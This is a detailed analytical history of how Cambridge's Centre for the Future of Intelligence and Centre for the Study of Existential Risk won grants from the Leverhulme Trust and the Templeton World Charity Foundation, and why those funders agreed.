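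The real figure was probably close to the maximum. Marshall wrote that the board had made £70 million of awards at its last meeting of 2015. Four centres at £10 million each would account for £40 million. Another £10 million went to arts scholarships and £3 million to prizes for younger researchers, which leaves £17 million for the fellowships, project grants and smaller awards on Marshall's list. That is plausible for a board that had awarded 62 project grants at one meeting the year before. If the centres had received far less, the other schemes would have had to be correspondingly larger. This is only a rough check, and it is better evidence for the four centres' combined funding than for CFI's share.

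The grant also gave CFI up to £1 million a year for only ten years, although a name such as "the Leverhulme Centre" might suggest a permanent endowment. If Cambridge had invested £10 million and spent 5% a year, as the Martin School seems to have done with its gift, CFI would have had £500,000 a year indefinitely. An endowment paying £1 million a year at the same rate would have required £20 million from the Trust. Ó hÉigeartaigh was open about the time limit in 2015 and said the centre would try to find longer-lasting funding.

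CFI was a large commitment for the Trust, but not a reckless one. The Trust made about £110 million of awards in 2015, so CFI's maximum grant was 9% of the year's total, and the four centres together came to 36%. Spread over ten years, CFI's grant was about £1 million a year, less than 1% of the Trust's annual giving. The arts scholarships announced at the same time cost as much as CFI and went to 59 organisations.

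The grant came from a new scheme and was far larger than the Trust's programme grants. Cambridge called it "unprecedented", which was true of the amount, but three other universities won the same award on the same day.

### Who ran the centre

Price led CFI as academic director from its opening until October 2021, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Huw Price*. His deputy was Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor of information engineering and a leading researcher in machine learning. Three partners, which Ó hÉigeartaigh called "spokes", each had a leader of their own:

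- Nick Bostrom at Oxford, where the work was based at FHI
- Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London
- Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of one of the most widely used textbooks on AI

Bostrom was the only one of the five whose career had focused on existential risk, though Price had co-founded CSER. Ghahramani, Shanahan and Russell were known for their AI research. Marshall told The Wall Street Journal that the team also included political scientists, lawyers and psychologists.

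CFI was separate from CSER, which described it in 2015 as "a stand-alone centre" that it would work with closely. Price was academic director of both. Cambridge placed CFI in its School of Arts and Humanities (University of Cambridge, 2016). This was unusual, since most AI projects belong to departments of computer science or engineering, and it reflected the role of Price and CRASSH in the bid.

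Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the grant to create about ten postdoctoral posts across the four universities and elsewhere. The first task was to hire an executive director, who would start in October 2016, and most research posts would begin the following April. At FHI's 2014 figure of about £77,000 a year per researcher, ten researchers would cost £7.7 million over ten years. That would leave about £2.3 million of the £10 million grant for the executive director, pay rises and everything else, so the grant was enough for the plan but not much more.

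### How the partners shared the money

Berkeley's share is the only one with a published figure. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), which explains why the grantmaker supported a new centre under Russell, lists about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust among the funding he already had.

Russell's part of the grant was $1.5 million. In December 2015, when £10 million was worth about $15 million, that was a tenth of the whole. The pound then fell, and by the time CFI opened in October 2016, £10 million was worth $12.3 million (Guihaire, 2016, *Stephen Hawking opens British artificial intelligence hub*), which made Russell's part about 12%. Depending on the exchange rate, it came to between £100,000 and £122,000 a year, enough for one researcher at FHI's costs and perhaps part of a student's costs.

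Some of this money supported the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell launched at Berkeley in August 2016, but it did not create the centre. TerraSwarm, a Berkeley research group whose co-investigator joined the centre, reported in *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016) that grants from the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute would help pay for the centre's research. Open Philanthropy described the same money as support for work by Russell and his students, and understood that he had already committed most of it or soon would. It also understood that Russell would not announce a centre without substantial new funding.

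Open Philanthropy, an AI-risk donor, supplied the Berkeley centre's founding grant of $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. Leverhulme's $150,000 a year was less than a seventh of this. Russell thought the centre could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year, so Leverhulme's money would have covered at most a tenth of that. Leverhulme had, however, already been paying for a small part of the research that went into the centre.

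The announcements give no figures for Oxford and Imperial. Bostrom said the grant would let FHI "significantly further scale up" its research. If Oxford and Imperial each received as much as Berkeley, Cambridge kept about two thirds of the money. But this is a guess, and FHI might well have negotiated for more because of its experience in the subject.

### The first projects

Stephen Hawking opened CFI on 19 October 2016. Its new website listed the projects its researchers would start with, and Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* gives six of them:

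- value alignment
- policy and responsible innovation
- how countries might regulate autonomous weapons
- the different kinds of intelligence
- AI systems as agents and as persons
- how science and values bear on the future of intelligence

Value alignment means making a machine reliably do what people want. Price told The Wall Street Journal in 2015 that it would be a major focus, with programmers working alongside ethicists and philosophers on the code that governs an AI's behaviour. Russell's research also centred on it. One approach he planned to study was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches what people do and works out what they are trying to achieve. For example, a machine that sees someone put on a coat before going outside might infer that the person wants to stay warm, and then turn up the heating without being told to.

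A seventh project, on trust and transparency, began at about the same time under the Cambridge machine learning researcher Adrian Weller, according to the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre for the Future* (2016). Cambridge also promised work on AI's effects on democracy in its launch announcement. Price later counted ten projects, including one on the stories people tell about AI. Each had an academic leader, and most employed at least one postdoctoral researcher.

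Judging by their titles alone, two of the six original projects were about governance. One covered policy and responsible innovation, and the other covered the regulation of autonomous weapons, which Ó hÉigeartaigh had given as an example of a near-term challenge. The work on value alignment dealt more directly with machines at or above human level, but it was mostly technical and philosophical. Research on how to govern very advanced AI was only one of several areas of work, even at a centre the Trust had funded to study AI's long-term impacts.

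## What did the Templeton World Charity Foundation pay for?

The Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) paid mostly for the study of catastrophes in general, with AI as one possible cause, whereas the Leverhulme Trust paid for a centre devoted to AI. TWCF made two three-year grants to CSER, totalling $4.35 million, and two much smaller grants to other Cambridge projects on AI. The first CSER grant began two months before the Leverhulme award, after CSER had spent more than two years looking for money.

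| Project | Led by | Period | Amount | TWCF's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing Extreme Technological Risk (CSER) | Huw Price | October 2015 to September 2018 | $2,744,668 | Other Charitable Purposes |
| A Science of Global Risk (CSER) | Martin Rees | December 2019 to November 2022 | $1,606,435 | Other Charitable Purposes |
| Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity (Jesus College) | John Cornwell | August 2017 to July 2019 | $195,421 | Big Questions |
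| Global AI Narratives (CFI) | Kanta Dihal | December 2018 to July 2021 | $229,960 | Big Questions |

### The three Templeton foundations

John Templeton, born in Tennessee in 1912, made his fortune running investment funds that bought shares around the world. He thought people still knew very little about the universe, and he wanted scientists to apply modern methods to questions about human nature and the divine. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF)'s *Sir John Templeton*, he founded three charities to carry this out: TWCF, the John Templeton Foundation and the Templeton Religion Trust. He died in 2008, so TWCF, like the Leverhulme Trust, had no living founder when CSER was looking for money.

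Academics often write just "Templeton" for any of the three, which makes it easy to credit the wrong one. They are separate but closely related organisations. The Templeton Religion Trust lists TWCF's president, Francis Campbell, as its own president. The John Templeton Foundation requires anyone seeking a large follow-on grant to find more than half the cost elsewhere, and money from either of the other two doesn't count. TWCF has a similar rule.

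TWCF's grants mostly follow themes that its founder set out in its charter. TWCF's *Our Purpose* lists six: big questions about the universe and humanity's place in it, character, individual freedom and free markets, genetics, genius, and voluntary family planning. TWCF's *Core Funding Areas* says that Big Questions receives more than 60% of the foundation's resources and covers human nature, the laws of the natural world, and God. Even a physicist applying under this heading has to explain what the project would mean for theology or philosophy. The suggested topics include multiverses, extraterrestrial life and prayer, but not AI or human extinction. These descriptions are current and may have been worded differently in 2015.

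CSER's subject was unusual for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, whose other grants from the period fit its themes well. The foundation's *Explore the projects we’ve funded* lists $1.8 million for a Brazilian association of Christians in science, $1.5 million for work on agency and quantum physics at Innsbruck, and $2.2 million for research at Oxford on the foundations of religion and morality. CSER's first grant was large by the foundation's standards and exceeded each of these, though it was well short of the $4.5 million that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, received for a programme on human flourishing.

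### Two years of near misses and small gifts

When Cambridge announced CSER in November 2012, it had no premises or long-term funding. Price soon asked FHI whether the two centres could apply for academic grants together, and in January 2013 they sent the European Research Council a proposal, "A New Science of Existential Risk", for a five-year programme. *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, a progress report from later that year, names four leaders: Price, Rees, Bostrom and Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist known for work on sustainability and what people owe to later generations.

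The bid was ambitious for a centre with no research staff. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead in April 2014 that the work in a large recent application, almost certainly this one, would cost around £5 million. The grant would have paid for a full-time director, eight or nine postdoctoral researchers, a project manager and an administrator. The proposal passed two rounds of assessment. CSER reported that the council ranked it highly but turned it down in the final round. An application to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council in autumn 2013 ended in much the same way.

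The applicants themselves described the proposal as "highly ranked", and unsuccessful applicants tend to quote the favourable parts of a rejection. Getting through two rounds is stronger evidence that the assessors took the subject seriously. The unfamiliar subject didn't rule the proposal out, though it may have hurt its chances in the last round, when the council had to choose between strong proposals and this one asked for a lot of money.

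Meanwhile the centre relied on gifts. Tallinn gave £60,000 to start it, which paid for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, travel, a website, workshops and some administrative help. Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz then became donors too. Wage worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives careers advice. Elenowitz ran a New York investment fund for new companies and had worked with Cambridge's fundraising office before. Wage seems to have come from the same circle as Tallinn, while Elenowitz was closer to an ordinary university donor.

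CSER did not publish the size of their gifts. These gifts probably made up the further £24,000 that Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned to Beckstead, which let Ó hÉigeartaigh move to Cambridge and work for CSER four days a week. By then someone had also promised £50,000 a year for three years, which was still £20,000 a year too little to employ one postdoctoral researcher. All these sums come to £234,000, less than a twentieth of the cost of the large proposal.

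Small gifts from AI-risk donors were more useful than their size suggests, because CSER could offer them as its share of a bigger project, which could help to bring in a conventional funder. One foundation that usually paid half the cost of a project had already shown interest. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that using donations to cover the other half for the first year might be the quickest way to launch the centre properly.

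### Was TWCF the unnamed foundation?

In the same conversation, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that CSER planned to submit a £1.5 million application to a "major foundation" at the end of May 2014 and expected an answer that November. He didn't name the foundation. It may well have been TWCF, though this is an inference.

The dates and sums both fit. By May 2015, about six months after the expected decision, the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy's *Philosophy at Cambridge* (2015) had reported that Price had "major Templeton funding" for CSER. TWCF's $2.74 million was worth about £1.8 million at the exchange rate of late 2015, within the £1.5 million to £2 million that Ó hÉigeartaigh had said would pay for a director, four postdoctoral researchers and half an administrator for three years. The grant also ran for exactly three years. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this stage the centre's "pilot phase", and TWCF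 later described its first grant as a "pilot project".

There are other possibilities. CSER was exploring several sources of money at once, including the foundation that liked to pay half, and it won funding for another project at about this time. In March 2015 CSER (2015) advertised for up to four researchers to work on "Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk", which was due to last two years. The unnamed foundation could have paid for that project instead, but the size of the application makes this less likely. At FHI's 2014 figure of £77,000 a year per researcher, four people for two years would cost £616,000, well under half of £1.5 million. TWCF is the likelier candidate, but no published account confirms it.

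### The first grant: extreme technological risk

The summary of the Templeton World Charity Foundation's first grant, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, starts with dangers that most readers already accept, such as asteroids and nuclear war. It then discusses new technologies, using AI and biotechnology as its two examples. The worry about most of them is that they could give a few people the power to do catastrophic harm. AI raises a second worry, that it could take this power "out of our hands altogether". This fear that people might lose control of the machines themselves motivates much long-term AI research.

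CSER promised to start with a rough model of what studying and managing such risks requires, put parts of it into practice, and improve it based on what worked and what failed. It would also publish scientific papers, set out good practice for reducing the risks, and bring more scholars, technologists and policymakers into the subject.

AI was therefore prominent in the case for the grant, but much less prominent in the jobs the grant paid for. CSER's *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015) advertised a project manager and three research posts, none of them specifically about AI.

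One post was about how to weigh extreme risks against other problems. Governments often use cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the expected gains and losses from a policy, but it works badly for very unlikely disasters. Suppose a technology has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected loss is 800,000 lives, enough to justify a large safety budget. But if the chance is 1 in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, and nobody has the data to tell which probability is right.

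The answer also depends on how much future people count. Economists often discount later benefits, and at a rate of 3% a year, a life saved in 200 years counts for less than a three-hundredth of a life saved today. Without the discount, the loss of every future generation outweighs almost anything else. CSER's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, the full advertisement for the post, lists AI, nuclear power, bioengineering and geoengineering as four technologies with both great benefits and great risks. The successful applicant would work under Dasgupta.

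Another post was for research on whether the culture of science is badly suited to managing extreme risks, and whether small changes to scientific practice would help. For example, a scientist who waits for strong evidence before announcing a danger is being properly careful by normal standards, but might speak up too late if the danger is a catastrophe that can only happen once.

The third post was the closest to AI governance, though AI was only one of its three example fields, alongside biotechnology and geoengineering. It covered how to make the people developing powerful technologies more aware of risk without discouraging innovation, what could be learned from the history of other technologies, and what different kinds of regulation could do.

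CSER divided its research into a general strand, on methods for any extreme technological risk, and a specific strand, on particular dangers. *Postdoctoral researcher*, a CSER advertisement from earlier in 2015, lists AI first among those dangers. TWCF's project belonged to the general strand, whose methods CSER planned to apply to particular technologies later. A funder mainly worried about AI might have preferred to pay for the specific strand straight away.

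The grant still changed the centre, which grew from one researcher to eight in the year to August 2016, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh (2016) in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update*. Of the seven whose subjects he gives, only Yang Liu, who studied decision theory for advanced AI, worked mainly on AI. The others studied subjects such as biological risks, disaster law and population ethics. Ó hÉigeartaigh attributed the emphasis on philosophy and social science partly to the reputations and opportunities CSER had started with, and wanted to hire more scientists and technologists later.

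CSER had other grants by then, so TWCF was not paying for all of these people, but it was probably the main source of funding. Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that without new money, the centre's overall funding would end in September 2018, the same month TWCF's grant ran out.

### The second grant: global risk

The second grant came after a gap of fourteen months and was worth about three fifths as much as the first. The current rules on the Templeton World Charity Foundation's compliance page may explain why its support came in separate pieces. The foundation doesn't normally fund projects for more than 36 months, the exact length of both CSER grants, and it generally won't pay for endowments. For all but small renewals, the applicant needs a plan to raise at least half the money from outside the Templeton foundations.

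If that last rule already applied in 2019, CSER would have needed at least another $1.6 million from elsewhere. CSER's *Fundraising Success* announced a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, which supports research at Cambridge, with matching money from philanthropists and foundations. This money may have helped CSER meet TWCF's rule, but CSER didn't link the two.

The new project's subject was broader. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* gives pandemics, biodiversity loss and "the malicious use of artificial intelligence" as its examples of global risks. The 2015 summary had raised the possibility that machines would escape human control, whereas the danger described in 2019 was that people would use them to do harm, which is also possible with much weaker AI.

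The main argument was that researchers usually study these risks one at a time, although they don't occur in isolation. A drought that cuts food exports will do more damage during a pandemic, for example, when ports are short of workers. The project had three parts:

- new tools to forecast global risks and model the connections between them
- practical policy proposals for managing the risks
- a wider community of people in government, industry and other fields who would use the research

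It also promised academic papers, policy reports, two books and material for the public. The second part could have included policy on AI, but CSER describes the staff as coming from climate change, volcanology and biotechnology. The three people it hired for the project in early 2020 were a geoscientist who had made video games to teach people about volcanoes, an engineer from the energy and water industries who worked part-time as Rees's assistant, and a molecular biologist with experience of international policy. CSER used a separate grant to recruit a computer scientist that year to study the risks of very general AI systems.

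AI probably became less prominent partly because CFI, which had opened in 2016, already covered it. Ó hÉigeartaigh called CFI an AI-focused project that CSER had "spun off". With a £10 million AI centre already at Cambridge, CSER had less reason to build its next large proposal around the subject. The change of leader may also have mattered, since Price, who led the first project, was working on decision theory and AI, whereas Rees had written about a wide range of threats. Either explanation could hold even if TWCF was still interested in AI, and nothing in the public summaries suggests that it asked for less emphasis on the subject.

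### What "Other Charitable Purposes" means

TWCF put both CSER grants under "Other Charitable Purposes", which is not one of its six core areas. The foundation doesn't explain the label in its descriptions of what it funds, but the label presumably covers worthwhile projects that fit none of the founder's themes.

This basis for a grant would be very different from that of Big Questions, whose projects are meant to discover something about human nature, the universe or the divine, and to make people more curious and humble about such things. CSER's projects were supposed to protect people by making a catastrophe less likely. Some of their philosophy, such as the work on what people owe to future generations, would have suited Big Questions, but CSER didn't promise any insight into religion.

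The label also makes the grants harder to treat as a precedent, because a researcher who read the foundation's list of themes would have found no obvious place for a proposal on extreme risk. The Leverhulme Trust, by contrast, had invited ideas on any subject in a public competition. The label alone doesn't show why TWCF went outside its themes. It may record only how the foundation classified the grants for its own accounts, in which case it is little evidence of how the staff judged the proposals.

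### Two smaller grants on AI

The two TWCF grants that were wholly about AI totalled $425,381, about 9% of what the foundation gave the four Cambridge projects. Both fell under Big Questions, so the foundation did fund AI research through its main programme, as long as the research was about what AI means to people.

Jesus College, Cambridge, used its $195,421 for three invitation-only conferences that brought together people working on machine learning and scholars of the humanities and religion. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* describes the programme. The first conference was about intelligent machines in films and novels, and the second covered ideas such as consciousness, memory and values. The third was about whether machine intelligence would improve or diminish people's moral and spiritual selves and make societies better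 or worse. Cornwell also planned three collections of essays.

The second conference was called "The Singularity Summit", after the idea that AI might one day improve so fast that nobody could predict what came next. Although that is a long-term subject, the conferences were mainly about how AI might affect ideas such as the soul and religious faith. They included little on how to keep powerful systems safe or who should control them, so they count as long-term AI research only if the term is defined generously.

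Global AI Narratives was more closely connected to governance. It followed an earlier project by CFI and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, on the stories that people in English-speaking Western countries tell about AI. The researchers had found that these stories were mostly about human-like robots, featured a narrow range of people, and tended to express either extreme hopes or extreme fears. They thought this distorted public debate about policy.

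The Templeton World Charity Foundation gave $229,960 to a new project, *Global AI Narratives*. The grant was for ten workshops around the world for scholars, artists and science communicators, a report from each workshop for policymakers and the media, and academic papers. The project's premise was that public perceptions largely determine how a country develops, uses and regulates AI. If so, policymakers who knew only American and European stories would misjudge how people elsewhere might respond. The research might inform AI regulation, but the project did not include designing rules for advanced systems.

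## Why did these funders say yes?

When they announced the awards, neither the Leverhulme Trust nor the Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) explained why it had preferred these proposals to others. Trinity College, Cambridge reported that Marshall called the Leverhulme centres a "vote-of-confidence" in British researchers, but he was speaking of all four winners. TWCF's page about the first CSER grant gives the applicants' case for the project, not the foundation's own reasons for funding it. Any explanation therefore has to rely on the funders' rules, the applicants' accounts and a comparison with similar bids that failed.

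### Why refusal was the normal outcome

Most grant applications fail, whatever their subject. According to *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015), more than 750 people applied for the Leverhulme Trust's early-career fellowships in one round and 100 got one, or about 13%. A proposal on the long-term future of AI was at a further disadvantage because it mixed distant disciplines and was very new.

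The best evidence on mixing disciplines comes from *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016), which analysed all 18,476 proposals sent to one Australian national scheme over five years. Applicants had to pick their fields from a list of 1,238 and give each a percentage. Bromham and colleagues turned these choices into a score from 0 to 1, using a formula biologists developed to measure the variety of species in a place. The score rises when a project divides its work evenly between fields and when the fields are far apart, so a biologist working with an artist scores higher than a biochemist working with a geneticist.

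Their fitted line gives a 20.5% chance of success for a proposal in a single field and 14.7% for one with the highest possible interdisciplinarity score. The pattern held in nearly all fields, even after they allowed for the number of investigators and the type of university. This doesn't prove that reviewers were biased. Interdisciplinary proposals might be weaker on average, since people from different fields need time to learn each other's language and some never do.

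Novelty seems to be a bigger problem. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team measured novelty as the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature.

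The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjustments for the topic, the author's record and how the proposal was written. Nearly all the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. Below that level, a little more novelty raised the score. Boudreau and colleagues could not assign novelty at random, and they accept that very novel ideas might be worse on average. But if the same pattern holds outside medicine, a 2013 proposal combining machine learning, moral philosophy and human extinction was probably novel enough to lose points.

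Other research mostly agrees. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, gave reviewers mock comments on proposals and found that a proposal's risks predicted their scores better than its strengths did. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a review of the evidence from medicine, judges peer review "probably anti-innovation". The main dissent is *Is novel research worth doing?*, which found no general bias against novel work at 49 journals and suggests that earlier case studies concentrated on notorious mistakes. But journals are an easier test, because reviewers can see whether the idea in a finished paper worked, whereas they have to guess with a grant proposal.

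These handicaps reduce a proposal's chances but don't eliminate them. Even the most interdisciplinary Australian proposals had about a one in seven chance of being funded, so an occasional grant for AI risk needs no special explanation. Two large grants to one small group in the same year are more surprising.

### Rules that favoured unusual bids

The Leverhulme Trust's competition asked for "disruptive" ideas from a mix of disciplines, which turned both handicaps into advantages. This fitted what Marshall had told academics at Kent in 2013. Fundermental's notes list incremental work and claims about practical impact among the common faults of failed applications. The Trust wanted a large change in understanding, and Marshall advised applicants to excite the trustees. The policy seems to have lasted, because in its *Trustees’ Annual Report* (2021) the Trust welcomes proposals that reflect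 a researcher's "personal vision" and take appropriate risks.

It may also have helped that trustees, several of them former Unilever employees, made the final decision instead of a panel of specialists. In the American experiment, researchers from outside the disease area gave scores 0.37 points higher than those inside it, apparently because specialists spot more flaws. But Boudreau and colleagues found that outsiders penalised very novel ideas as much as specialists did. A lay board might overlook technical weaknesses in a plan to study advanced AI but still find the subject too strange.

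The rules explain how Cambridge could enter such a bid much better than they explain why it won. Every university was invited to bid, and a familiar subject could also meet the test. The Dundee centre, for instance, promised, in the words of the Leverhulme Trust (2016), to "disrupt the current inertia" in forensic science. The European Research Council also lets researchers choose their subject, yet it had turned down the large bid from CSER and FHI. TWCF's rules were a disadvantage, since extreme risk fitted none of its themes. Open rules are therefore an important part of the explanation only in CFI's case.

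### Well-known applicants

CSER's founders knew their subject had a reputation problem. When they launched the centre in 2012, one of them said that Cambridge could give these issues the "academic respectability" they deserved, according to the University of Cambridge. Among the founders, Rees was Astronomer Royal and Price held a famous chair in philosophy. CSER also recruited Stephen Hawking to its advisory panel. By April 2014, the centre's first priority was raising money, and its second included adding influential people to its boards. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that CSER had to be "powerful" in academia and politics for its research to affect policy.

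There is some reason to think this strategy would work on reviewers. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises studies of grant selection as showing that funders are bad at backing novel proposals, "especially from scholars with a more modest academic standing". If so, a strange idea counts less against a proposal when it comes from a famous person. The American experiment can't test this, because the reviewers didn't know whose work they were scoring.

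Marshall denied that prestige counted. He said the Leverhulme Trust ignored citation scores and looked only at the project's potential and the applicants' ability to carry it out. But an applicant's past work is the obvious evidence of that ability.

The European refusal is a more serious objection. Price, Rees, Bostrom and Dasgupta led that bid, and it would be hard to find four more distinguished people willing to put their names to a programme on existential risk. Their eminence may have got them to the final round, but it wasn't enough to win.

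None of those four was an AI researcher, but three of CFI's five leaders were. A reviewer who thought superintelligent machines belonged in science fiction could dismiss a philosopher, or even Hawking, as an outsider, but it was harder to dismiss Stuart Russell, whose textbook many computer scientists had learned from. Russell's involvement was fairly recent, and Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead in 2014 that FHI's work on AI risk had helped bring it about.

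Rees may have mattered more than anyone else in winning CSER's two Templeton grants. He had won the Templeton Prize in 2011, so he was already well known among the Templeton charities. The prize came from the John Templeton Foundation, not TWCF, so it is limited evidence about TWCF's decision. Still, TWCF was unlikely to think an applicant was a crank when a sister foundation had honoured him four years earlier.

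### Broad proposals

The project names became less alarming over time. The bid for "A New Science of Existential Risk" failed in 2013. TWCF funded "Managing Extreme Technological Risk", and the Leverhulme Trust funded a centre on "the Future of Intelligence", whose name did not include the word "risk".

CFI's remit was also wider than CSER's. In Ó hÉigeartaigh's announcement, Price spoke of making good use of AI's opportunities. The wider remit gave reviewers several reasons to approve. They could value the work on keeping human-level AI safe if they expected it in thirty years, or the work on autonomous weapons even if they thought human-level AI would never arrive.

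CSER's project for TWCF was entirely about danger, but it was broad in another way, because AI was only one of several dangers it covered. CSER's *Managing extreme technological risks* lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and ecological collapse before advanced AI. A foundation could support this project without having an opinion about AI.

The applicants were open about the dramatic part of their case. The summary of the TWCF project ends with the hope of making it less likely that humanity will be "wiped out by its own technological success". The announcement of CFI began with machines that match human intelligence, and CSER included Russell's view that their arrival would be "the biggest event in human history". That text was written after the award, so the proposal may have had a different emphasis, but the Trust's own announcement also stressed the long term.

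Breadth can also hurt a proposal. In the Australian data, broader proposals were less likely to succeed, and Marshall listed vague research plans among the usual reasons for rejection. The European bid was also broad, covering existential risks of every kind. Broad framing probably helped most with TWCF, where it turned a proposal partly about AI into one about protecting humanity from its own inventions.

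### The public warnings of 2014 and 2015

Between the European refusal and the Leverhulme award, people began discussing AI risk in newspapers. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. That December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The conference in Puerto Rico and Musk's $10 million donation followed in January 2015.

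AI was also visibly improving, which made the warnings easier to take seriously. Business Insider's *Cambridge University is opening a £10 million centre to study the impact* linked CFI to Google's £400 million purchase of the London company DeepMind and to Facebook's new AI laboratory in Paris. DeepMind's own founders were saying that the technology could do harm in the wrong hands. Ghahramani likewise justified the new centre by pointing to machines that could recognise images, translate languages and drive cars.

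The timing suited the Leverhulme bid well. The Trust opened its competition in the same month as Hawking's warning. Kent had picked its candidate by mid-March 2015, when Research Professional's Funding Insight first published Fundermental's account. If Cambridge kept to a similar timetable, its academics were comparing proposals within weeks of the Puerto Rico conference. An idea that Price had admitted in 2012 could sound like science fiction now had the support of leading computer scientists and a great deal of press coverage.

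The evidence is circumstantial, since the trustees did not mention the news as a reason. Publicity could even have hurt the bid by making a sober research proposal look like part of a media scare. But the board would probably have found the subject less plausible two years earlier.

The dates don't fit well for TWCF. If TWCF was the unnamed foundation in Beckstead's notes, CSER planned to apply to it in May 2014, before *Superintelligence* appeared, and expected an answer in November, before Hawking spoke to the BBC. Martin's gift came nine years earlier, so none of this could have influenced it.

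### A taste for large questions

Martin is the clearest example of a funder who liked large questions. He had already decided to pay for research on humanity's future, and Bostrom was good at explaining why that future mattered. In *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, Sandberg says that Bostrom is at his best when explaining why a question is "the most important thing in the universe". A benefactor could fund such a question because it fascinated him, without first asking, as a research council would, which discipline it belonged to.

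TWCF seems to have had a similar taste, since most of its money goes to questions about the universe and humanity's place in it. The opening of a film about CSER made for the foundation suits that interest. According to CSER, the film begins with the idea that the Earth has existed for 45 million centuries and that this is the first in which one species holds the planet's future in its hands. But the film came after the grant, and the foundation classified the project outside its Big Questions programme. Its taste may have made the staff more receptive without being the official reason for the award.

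The Leverhulme Trust liked curiosity-driven research in general. In the newsletter that announced CFI, it also described grants for a philosopher's book on whether absences and nothingness are real, a study of how water drops skate over thin films of air, and research on Raphael's drawings. The Trust was clearly comfortable with work that had no obvious use, which helped an unusual proposal. These grants do not suggest a special concern for the fate of humanity, and Marshall insisted that the Trust had no hidden agenda.

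### The people who wrote the bids

One organiser, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, connects most of these grants. He trained in genomics and managed research programmes at FHI from 2011 to 2015, where he set up the collaboration with Amlin. He was then CSER's founding executive director and, according to his biography at CRASSH, developed the centre "from concept to physical centre", raised its money and recruited its researchers. In 2015 he helped to develop CFI and the Strategic AI Research Centre, an Oxford and Cambridge venture funded by the Future of Life Institute. Such biographies usually give their subjects plenty of credit, but Cambridge also named him as Price's partner in the CFI proposal.

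This mattered because the best-known people were busy. CSER's three founders all had other full-time jobs in 2014, and one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's main tasks at FHI was to spare Bostrom from management and meetings with funders. In April that year, Ó hÉigeartaigh was moving from 30% of his time at CSER to 80%. CRASSH was also lending CSER a little of an administrator's time, more than a year before the two centres won the CFI award together.

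The £84,000 that CSER had received from Tallinn and others by April 2014 paid for part of this work. CSER then won about £1.8 million from TWCF and helped Cambridge to win up to £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust. Together, these grants were worth up to roughly £140 for every pound of the early gifts. This ratio overstates the gifts' effect, since Price, CRASSH and the university also contributed, and some of the bids might have gone ahead anyway. Even so, paying an organiser for a few months may have achieved more per pound than anything else that AI-risk donors funded at Cambridge.

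A paid organiser can also keep applying after a refusal. Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier research in which applicants abandoned between a third and a half of their rejected projects. If each bid has a 15% chance, close to the Australian figure for the most interdisciplinary proposals, and the results are independent, a group that applies five times has a 56% chance of at least one grant. CSER was preparing new applications soon after its European refusal.

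Yet good organisers can't have set the winning bids apart, because universities across Britain put staff to work on the Leverhulme competition. At Kent, ten groups wrote proposals with help from the research office. Ó hÉigeartaigh also arrived at FHI six years after Martin's gift, and was already working there when it joined CSER's European bid. His work best explains why CSER and CFI had credible proposals ready when a funder was willing to listen.

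### What the refusals rule out

The table compares the bid that failed in 2013 with four that succeeded. The failed bid had most of the supposed advantages of the others. All five covered more than the dangers of AI, so breadth alone cannot explain why only four succeeded.

| Bid | Free choice of subject | Eminent leaders | AI researchers among the leaders | AI risk in the news at the time | Result |
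|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI to the Martin School, 2005 | Within a broad theme | No | No | No | Funded |
| CSER and FHI to the European Research Council, 2013 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Refused in the final round |
| CSER to TWCF, probably 2014 | No | Yes | No | Partly | Funded |
| Bostrom to the European Research Council, 2015 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Funded |
| CFI to the Leverhulme Trust, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Funded |

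No single explanation fits every grant, so the funders probably said yes for different reasons. FHI won its first grant when Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow with no eminent partners. CSER had no AI researcher among its leaders when it won TWCF's money, and the money did not come through an open-topic competition.

The two European bids are the most useful to compare, because the funder was the same and Bostrom took part in both. By 2015 he had a bestselling book and the subject was in the news. He also asked for €2 million, whereas the earlier bid had sought about £5 million, and he proposed a general theory of decisions, with AI as one example. Any of these changes could explain the different outcomes, but they happened together, so we can't tell from these bids which one did.

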